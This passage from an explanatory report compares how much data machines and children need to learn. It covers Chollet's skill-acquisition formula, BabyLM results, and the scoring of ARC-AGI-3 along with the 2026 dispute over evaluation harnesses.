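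Later results give each side some support. EMPA's speed shows how much learning time suitable built-in knowledge can save. But EfficientZero and BBF succeeded on Atari 100k with no built-in knowledge of igloos or ladders, which suggests that starting from nothing is less of a handicap than the reviewer's objection implies, at least after the first few minutes. Botvinick and colleagues might point out that both systems also benefited from years of research on how to learn Atari games.

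### Chollet's answer: count prior knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, proposed including both kinds of advantage in the measurement. He argued that a high score at a single task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can achieve it by writing a solution into the program or by supplying as much training data as it needs. In either case, the score doesn't show how well the system generalises.

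Skill at chess can be good evidence of a person's general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can assume that a strong player learned it using a general ability that would also have worked for other things. A chess program may have reached the same strength in a way that is useless for anything but chess. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure if we care only about the task. But he proposes measuring intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

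#### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet defines the intelligence I of a system as

I = average over T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- T is a task. The average covers a chosen range of tasks, called the scope.
- ω is the weight an evaluator gives to the task, and θ is the level of skill the system has to reach.
- C is a curriculum, which means the series of situations and feedback the system learns from. The sum Σ covers the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of each one.
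- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of a solution to the task that the best solution to the training situations does not provide. It is zero if what works in training is all the system needs.
- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E is experience, the amount of new and relevant information the system receives during training, relative to the length of the solution.

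A system therefore gets a high value if it learns difficult tasks from little prior knowledge (P) and little experience (E). Because E includes only relevant information, most of a 20-year-old's 117,000 waking hours would add almost nothing to E for Frostbite. P would include what the person had learned in those hours, but only as far as it helps with the game.

To measure these quantities, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. H(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest one that does so when y is already available. If S is the shortest program that plays the game at the required level, and S′ is the shortest one that does as well as possible in training, then

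GD = H(S | S′) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | system before training)] / H(S)

The formula for E adds up how much the data at each training step would shorten the description of S, given the system's state at that step, and divides the total by H(S). Information that the system failed to absorb counts again the next time it appears, so a forgetful learner builds up a large E.

#### A worked example

Two hypothetical systems learn the same puzzle game and finish with the same score. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and 600 of those bits go beyond what the practice levels require, so the generalisation difficulty (GD) is 0.6. There is only one task and one possible curriculum for each system, and we can set ω, θ and p(C) to 1.

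System A starts with 200 of the solution's 1,000 bits and receives 1,000 bits of relevant information during practice. System B starts with 900 bits of the solution, built in by its developers, but it learns badly and has to receive 600 bits of information to gain the missing 100 before it can play.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 100% | 100% |
| Prior knowledge, P | 0.2 | 0.9 |
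| Experience, E | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Intelligence, 0.6 / (P + E) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A and B would tie on a test of final skill. B would rank first on a test that counted only practice, because it needed 40% less information. Chollet's formula ranks A first because B's developers had supplied most of the solution.

The example also shows a weakness in judging by one task. A program with the complete solution built in would have P = 1 and E = 0, and so a value of 0.60, higher than either learner's. Averaging over many tasks reduces this problem, since developers cannot build in solutions to tasks they have not foreseen. The choice of tasks therefore matters as much as the formula.

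#### Why nobody can calculate it exactly

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity for every possible input. If one could, we could use it in a second program that goes through all strings of symbols in order and prints the first whose complexity is above a billion bits. If the second program is shorter than a billion bits, this is a contradiction, because the string's complexity means that no program that short can print it. If the second program is longer, we can raise the limit until the same contradiction appears.

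File compression can give an upper limit on the complexity of data, because a compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the data. But P and E depend on the difference between two complexities, and upper limits on both do not limit the difference. For a person, P would also require a complete description of the brain before the task began. Even if this were possible, evaluators would still have to choose the tasks, their weights and the probability of each curriculum.

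The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to designing tests than as something to calculate. Evaluators can choose tasks that neither people nor machines have practised, and that require only knowledge both can be expected to have. Chollet took this approach in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require little knowledge beyond what people are born with. The approach depends on knowing what each system has already learned, which was easy for DQN but is much harder for language models, which are trained on more text than any person could read.

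## What counts as few data for a model pretrained on vast amounts of text?

The answer depends on whether we count only the data a model gets for the task or also the data from its pretraining. In 2016 the usual complaint about neural networks was that they needed hundreds of hours to learn one game. Today a language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This in-context learning can take as few examples as a person would need, but it is possible only because of the model's long pretraining.

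Suppose a twelve-year-old and a language model both see four words from an invented language with their plurals, and both then form the plural of a fifth word correctly. Both learned the rule from four examples, but this does not show that the model learns as efficiently as the child, because the model had much more practice with language beforehand. Chollet's formula would count that practice as prior knowledge, but someone would still have to estimate how much more of it the model had.

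### The words a child hears

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, cite an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. That makes 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, this is roughly 1.5 trillion words:

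1.5 trillion / 84 million ≈ 18,000

1.5 trillion / 24 million ≈ 62,500

Llama 2 was trained on at least 18,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard. Even at 7 million words a year, a person would need more than 200,000 years to hear that many words.

Other estimates of children's input are higher. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts it at 100,000 to 1 million words a month. A child who heard a million words every month until the age of 12 would hear 144 million, still about 10,000 times less than Llama 2's training data. Reading makes little difference, since fifty books of 50,000 words each would add only 2.5 million words a year. Llama 2 is an old model, but the ratio is unlikely to have shrunk, since Frank notes that even open models routinely train on trillions of words.

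### How much the examples in a prompt teach

In-context learning seems to require more text than a child hears. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, wanted to test the models with prompts alone. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this did not work, because models trained on so little text do not develop robust in-context learning. It cites earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind in-context learning, which finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continues it in the same way, developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The lower figure is more than 20 times what a twelve-year-old has heard, even on the estimate of 7 million words a year.

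Models may also learn less from examples in a prompt than they appear to. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 88 billion tokens of text, filtered to remove concepts, facts and vocabulary that American schools teach after fifth grade. Examples in the prompt improved the models' performance on elementary-school material but made no meaningful difference on more advanced material. Extra training after pretraining had the same result, and making the models larger helped only modestly with problems just beyond the curriculum.

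These results suggest that a few examples mostly bring out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. If so, an evaluator who counts only the examples wrongly attributes to them abilities that came mostly from pretraining. The largest of these models had 5 billion parameters (connection strengths), which is small by current standards, and larger models may learn more from their prompts. Even a deliberately limited model gets far more language data than a child, since 88 billion tokens is nearly 800 times the highest BabyLM estimate for a twelve-year-old.

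### Sights and sounds

A common reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in, so the comparison changes if we measure data in bytes. A twelve-year-old has been awake for about 55,000 hours. Stored as compressed video at a modest one megabit per second, what the child saw and heard would take up about 25 terabytes. By this rough count, the child has had about three times as much data as Llama 2, whose training text comes to 8 terabytes at about four bytes per token.

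The reply is convincing for abilities that depend on sight and movement. People who play Frostbite for the first time have watched objects fall, float and collide for years, and a count of words leaves all of that out. The reply is less convincing for language, because most of those 25 terabytes are frames that hardly differ from the ones before, and very little of the data has anything to do with grammar.

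Pictures have not helped language models in the BabyLM competition so far. Competitors could train on images with captions, but in 2024 none of their models beat the organisers' own. Pictures may add little to text, or current networks may be bad at combining the two. Warstadt and colleagues gave the second explanation for similar results from the first round.

Two studies have trained networks on recordings of individual children's lives. In one, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a head-mounted camera that a child called Sam wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of Sam's waking hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. The network had no built-in knowledge of language, yet it learned to match many words with the things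 they refer to, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Learns Language Like a Child*. This is good evidence that a simple learner can acquire some word meanings from a child-sized amount of experience, although matching words to pictures is only a small part of knowing a language.

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues used much fuller recordings, from the first thousand days of children's lives, in *The Richness of Experience* (*Science*, 2026). Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) describes the method in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, for the Russian magazine *N + 1*. The researchers trained a separate model for each of eight children on the speech that child had heard, one day at a time and in the original order. After each day's training, the model reviewed that day's speech to imitate how sleep consolidates memories.

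After about one simulated year, the models could recognise the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words, at almost the same pace as the children. Models that received only part of the recordings, or that did not repeat each day's speech, learned far fewer words. The models learned from sound alone, so they could not have connected words with the objects around the child. But they had no more speech to learn from than the children did, and no text.

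### Does pretraining correspond to evolution and upbringing?

Another defence of large models is that people have had a kind of pretraining too. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of evolution, followed by upbringing, prepare people to learn new tasks, so it is fair to treat a model's pretraining as the equivalent of both and count only the data it is given for the task. The comparison helps to explain why untrained networks learn so slowly, since they lack the expectations that evolution and upbringing give people.

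The human genome is too small to store anything like a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or about 750 megabytes. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 190 times as much. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Natural selection may have acted on an enormous number of animals, but only what fits in the genome reaches the next generation. The genome's size supports the contrast that Lake and colleagues drew between evolution, which changed the brain's structure, and training, which only adjusts connection strengths. But it does not show that people are born knowing little, because a short set of instructions can produce a complicated brain.

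The kind of data is a bigger problem for the comparison. Evolution is unlikely to have given people knowledge of recent inventions, as Hansen and colleagues pointed out for writing systems, so what a person knows about English spelling, chess openings or computer programs must come from upbringing. The 24 to 84 million words already include the speech a child hears during that upbringing, so evolution does not explain why the model needs thousands of times more text.

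Training text also contains worked solutions to a vast number of problems, and a model may have trained on the exact problem that an evaluator later sets, which is known as contamination. Children also learn from other people's answers, at school and at home, but they see far fewer of them, and evolution supplies none. The comparison with evolution is therefore reasonable for general expectations, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight, but much weaker for tasks that people have written about at length.

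### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM avoids much of this argument by limiting the amount of training text. Since 2023 its organisers have invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by adolescence. A harder version allows at most 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years of life. More than half of the original training text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was intended or suitable for children.

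The first round used three main kinds of test:

- BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.
- GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test understanding, for instance by asking whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models first get extra training on labelled examples of each task, which is called fine-tuning.
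- MSGS tests for shortcuts. A model trains on sentences that it could classify either by a grammatical feature, such as containing an adjective, or by a superficial one, such as containing the word "the". New sentences then show which rule it learned. A score of 1 means that it always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always follows the superficial one.

Thirty-one teams took part in 2023. The table compares the winner, ELC-BERT, with the best of the organisers' own models and with Llama 2.

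| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Organisers' best model | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 |

The winner, ELC-BERT, scored higher overall than Llama 2 (0.74 to 0.71), but this does not make it the better language model. Most of its lead came from MSGS. Llama 2 did better on GLUE, even though ELC-BERT had extra training for each task and Llama 2 had only examples in its prompt. The grammar result is more impressive, because the best models came within about 3 percentage points of people on BLiMP. A network therefore does not need trillions of words to learn most of the English grammar in that test.

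ELC-BERT uses a network design that its developers had adapted to small data sets, and it learns by filling in hidden words in its training text. Many other teams presented easy text before hard text, which sounds more like how children learn, but this mostly failed to help. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the competition, concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, but do not yet do so in a way that is plausible for people.

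The winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, learned both by filling in hidden words and by predicting the next word. Models that year also did better when their developers used more computing power, often by training on the same text many more times. The organisers thought hundreds of repetitions were unrealistic for a child, so from 2025 they limited competitors to the equivalent of about ten passes through the text.

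They also began to score human-likeness separately. The new tests compare a model's results with human data, such as how people inflect invented words, how long they take to read each word and the order in which they learn words. In 2025, no competitor training on 100 million words beat a version of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained under the new limit. The best entry, which used a diffusion method, averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for GPT-BERT. With 10 million words, a model whose training concentrates on the hidden words it predicts least accurately scored 58.3, slightly above the organisers' best result of 57.3, and another entry raised the best human-likeness score from 19.8 to 31.5.

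The 2026 round added a multilingual version, in which developers choose how to divide 100 million tokens among English, Dutch and Chinese. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that they kept the limit on repetition. They also allowed images and feedback from a larger model in the main competition, because the separate contests for these had attracted few entries and no better results. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tests, which included a surprise task on everyday physical reasoning. By September the best grammar scores were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The English score is lower than ELC-BERT's in 2023, but competitors could then repeat the text without limit.

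### What small-data models still lack

These models do best on grammar. On a test of basic world knowledge in 2025, their scores stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the normal rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

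BabyLM models lack in-context learning, which is their most important difference from large models. A BabyLM model may need thousands of labelled examples to learn one of the GLUE tasks, and since 2025 the organisers have capped the number at 10,000. Although the model is pretrained on a child-sized amount of data, it needs far more examples of the task than a person would.

| Learner | Data before the task | Data on the task |
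|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 924 hours of Frostbite |
| BabyLM model | up to 100 million words | up to 10,000 labelled examples |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | a few examples in the prompt |
| Twelve-year-old | 24 to 84 million words, and everything else in 12 years of life | a few examples |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, each of the three machines uses far more data than the child in at least one column.

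Frank's study suggests a reason for this. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day. To measure this change, Frank analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In simplified form, the model is

odds that a child says a given word at age t ∝ t^κ

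where the odds are the probability that the child says the word divided by the probability that the child does not. If κ is 1, every hour of experience counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. In the five groups of children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed around 1, so later text taught them no more efficiently than earlier text.

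Children's word learning may speed up because their memory and attention mature, or because the words they already know help them work out new ones. The second explanation is a form of learning to learn, one of the ingredients that Lake and colleagues proposed in 2016. Frank's study cannot separate the two explanations, and it relies on parents' reports of what children say, which may miss words that children understand but don't say.

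The finding is compatible with the recordings from the first thousand days, where the models' vocabulary grew at nearly the same pace as the children's. A vocabulary can grow faster and faster even if each hour counts equally, because many words may be close to being learned at the same time, so the matching curves do not show that those models became more efficient. Frank's result also complicates the 2016 standard, because the number of examples that "people need" to learn a word falls from thousands to a handful within a few years. A fair data budget therefore has to specify the age of the people.

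### Practising how to combine words

A network can also learn to learn if its developers give it the right practice. In 2023 Brenden Lake, the 2016 article's first author, and Marco Baroni published a test of this idea in *Nature*. The test addressed an old objection by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that human thought is systematic and that neural networks do not explain why. For instance, anyone who understands "Ann thanked Ben" can also understand "Ben thanked Ann".

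Lake and Baroni's method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a long series of small invented languages. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes each language as having made-up words that stand for symbols, and rules for combining them. For example, "mip" might mean a red circle, "tob" a blue circle and "dree" an instruction to repeat whatever came before. A learner who has seen "mip", "tob" and "mip dree" with their meanings should be able to work out that "tob dree" means two blue circles. Because the meanings change from one language to the next, the network cannot memorise them and has to use the examples in its input.

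After this training, the network could interpret new combinations from a few examples, and its errors resembled people's. It did this without a large body of English text, so training on trillions of words is not the only route to this kind of learning. But it first needed a great deal of practice, all of it on closely similar tasks. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains in statistical terms that each new combination lies outside the examples for that language, but working out new combinations is by then a familiar kind of problem. The same could be true of people, who may have acquired a general method for combining ideas through long experience.

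Later papers found weaknesses in the network. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports several examples in which it failed to combine what it had learned. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) adds that the network generalises poorly beyond its practice problems and depends heavily on their details. The paper also objects that Lake and Baroni showed only how the network behaves, without explaining why it should be systematic.

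That last objection matters for a theory of the mind but not for the 2016 standard, which concerns only what a system can do after a given amount of experience. The network's failures matter for both, because a person who has understood "dree" can normally use it with any suitable word, whereas the network's success depends on how closely a new problem resembles those it was trained on. *Compositional-ARC* extends the same training method to spatial puzzles, which shows that the method is useful beyond invented languages, but the developers still had to design training problems for the new kind of task.

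## How is learning efficiency on unfamiliar tasks scored against people, and how do current systems do?

The main test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which gives people and AI systems the same unfamiliar games and compares how many actions they need to win. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%. In November one scored 100%, meaning it finished every level and was, on the whole, at least as efficient as a typical person who finished the same level. But the same model scored 70% when it could not carry its private reasoning from one move to the next, and people dispute which score describes it better.

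### From grid puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1, originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to another grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers does not help, and a few pairs are too little data for ordinary statistical learning.

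Progress was slow at first. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run these tests, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 was an early reasoning model, a language model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In December 2024 it scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes.

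ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but combined several rules or steps in each puzzle, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle.

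The first two versions of ARC-AGI give every test taker the same few examples at the start. The puzzles can therefore show whether a system finds a rule from that much data, but not how much data it needs. They also don't require test takers to look for information. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that measure how much data a system needs and require it to look for information.

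### The games in ARC-AGI-3

The test consists of 135 small games that the foundation's designers made for it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The player starts out knowing only that this is a game, which actions are available and that the goal is to win. The player must work out what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

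The designers can assume only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic expectations about the world. These include that objects persist, collide, and fall or bounce, that some things are inside others, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers leave out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A picture of a key would break these rules because it would help people guess the goal, as it did in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues.

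To check that the games differ from one another, the foundation uses a method related to the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula. Two games are probably too similar if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check is lenient. If each separate solution were 1,000 lines long and the two had 900 lines in common, a joint program would need 1,100 lines. That is only 45% shorter than 2,000, so the pair would pass.

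Other checks remove games that a player could win by luck. A program that presses buttons at random must not finish any level after the tutorial within a million steps. The foundation's general limit is one success in 10,000 random attempts, but it allows first levels to be easier. In one game, random play solves the first level once in 355 attempts.

#### What "solvable by people" means

About ten members of the public then play each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. They get one attempt of about 20 minutes, and nobody tells them that the session is related to AI. The foundation considers a game for the test only if at least two of them finish every level. By the time it published the benchmark, 486 people had made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

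The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. This is true in the sense that people can solve every game, but not everyone who tries a game finishes it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded in the time available.

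### How the scoring works

A system's score is its Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished that level. With an even number of players, it is the slower of the middle two. If a system finishes the level in a actions, its level score is

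S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A system that takes as many actions as the baseline scores 100%. One that takes twice as many keeps a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. Without the square, a system that needed twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, which the foundation considers too generous. The cap of 115% prevents a single shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.)

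For a game with n levels, of which the system finished the first k, the game score is

E = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + … + n)]

The right-hand part is a weighted average in which level 6 counts six times as much as level 1 and unfinished levels count as zero. The left-hand part stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the earlier ones very fast. The total score is the average over all games.

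Here is an invented game with six levels, of which the system finishes five:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 115% (capped) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 115% (capped) | 4.60 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 3.20 |
| 6 | 60 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 11.85 and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 56%. On the five levels it finished, the system was only slightly less efficient than people, taking 133 actions against a baseline of 113. Most of the lost credit comes from level 6, which it did not finish. If it had finished that level in the baseline number of actions, its score would have been 85%.

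The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because long runs are expensive. It argues that this hardly affects scores, since a model that slow would get no more than 4% for the level. But a model that runs out of actions on level 2 loses the chance to do well on levels 3 to 6, which count for much more.

### What the score does not count

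Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, or use tools its developer has built in, without lowering its score. The score also doesn't account for the computation used for this reasoning or the data used in pretraining. In terms of Chollet's formula, RHAE measures part of a system's experience and none of its prior knowledge.

The foundation publishes the cost of each run, which gives some idea of how much computation it used. The run in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of its 55 games. People in the baseline study were paid about $130 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. People would therefore still do far better in a comparison by cost.

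Another criticism, from the online commenter momom2, is that the foundation takes its baseline only from people who succeeded and then heavily penalises anything below it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scored 50% would therefore be about as good as the average tester, not half as good. By the same reasoning, a score close to 100% is more impressive, because few people would reach it.

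The baseline can also be imprecise on the hardest levels. If only two of ten people finish a game, the slower of the two sets the baseline for its last level. An earlier version of the rules used the second-best player on each level, which made the baseline more sensitive to luck. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, which together added about half a percentage point to scores.

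### Results from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In a preview competition the previous summer, a far simpler program scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small convolutional network to predict which actions would change the screen. The foundation describes this program as searching through as many actions as possible to win by chance, which suggests that its score owed little to understanding the games.

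OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scores differ because the foundation ran the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses the company's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise the history when it gets too long. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

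Astra also used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. That figure presumably refers to the adapter, because a model that beat the median on 96% of all levels would score far above 62.7%. The adapter could still reach 99.9% overall because the extra credit for fast levels can offset slower ones.

Other companies caught up within weeks. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). All scores come from the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation keeps secret but has to send to the companies' servers during a test.

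| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

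The best models now match or beat the human baseline when they can keep their reasoning, but fall well short otherwise. Many smaller models still do badly. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

The older puzzles are also close to solved. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. But a model that does well on the puzzles can still do badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

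#### The competition results

The foundation also runs a yearly competition for open-source systems, which must work offline. It tests them on a separate private set that only a few trusted parties can see. According to Faisal, the 2026 results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

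Competitors can design and train a system specifically for ARC, so these scores show how well a specialised system can learn new games or puzzles of a familiar kind. The scores in the table come from the foundation's tests of commercial models, which are meant to show how well a general system handles games that its developers did not prepare it for.

### Why the harness changes the score so much

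To win one of these games, a player has to remember what it has tried and what it concluded. OpenAI found that the official harness made this difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 frames.

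OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model. It kept the model's reasoning from move to move and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show the same effect at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

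| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more effort led to much higher scores and lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. The foundation does each run only once, so the differences of about a percentage point in the last column may be chance. The pattern probably arises because a model with a good memory has to work out each rule only once, while a model that doesn't retain the rules has to repeat the work and sometimes gets it wrong.

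TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning turned off. In that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from a better record of the game.

A harness can also tell the model how to approach the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with an official score of 13.3%. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran games with scores below 80% at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. The method is close to what Lake and colleagues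 called model building in 2016. The foundation observed that Astra did something similar by itself, writing each game's rules in a shorthand it had made up.

### Which score describes the model?

The foundation argues for a minimal harness because a general system should not need outside help with a new task. Its best evidence comes from a harness that researchers at Duke University designed after seeing three public games. In a version of another game, tr87, the harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The tr87 result suggests that models can read the games well enough, even though they receive each frame as text. But the two results together show that a harness can contain strategies that suit some games and not others, in which case part of the score is due to the people who designed it.

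OpenAI's two settings are different, because they contain no strategy for the games. OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its products run them that way. On this view, the official harness tested the model under conditions that users never meet. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to Noqta, Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all of a company's customers, but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

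As TNW points out, the most widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is misleading because only Astra had the adapter. But most of the improvement has to come from the model, not from the harness as TNW's headline claims, because Astra scored much higher than Sol even when both had the same setup. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With reasoning preserved, it rose from 38.3% to about 99%, although Sol's result is for the public games and Astra's for the semi-private ones.

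For a comparison with people, the adapter score seems more appropriate. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and their baseline would have been very different without this memory. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions and for measuring how well a model decides what to write down. The choice of score can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness but trails it with the adapter. Since September, the foundation has reported the two scores separately.

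### When practice replaces adaptation

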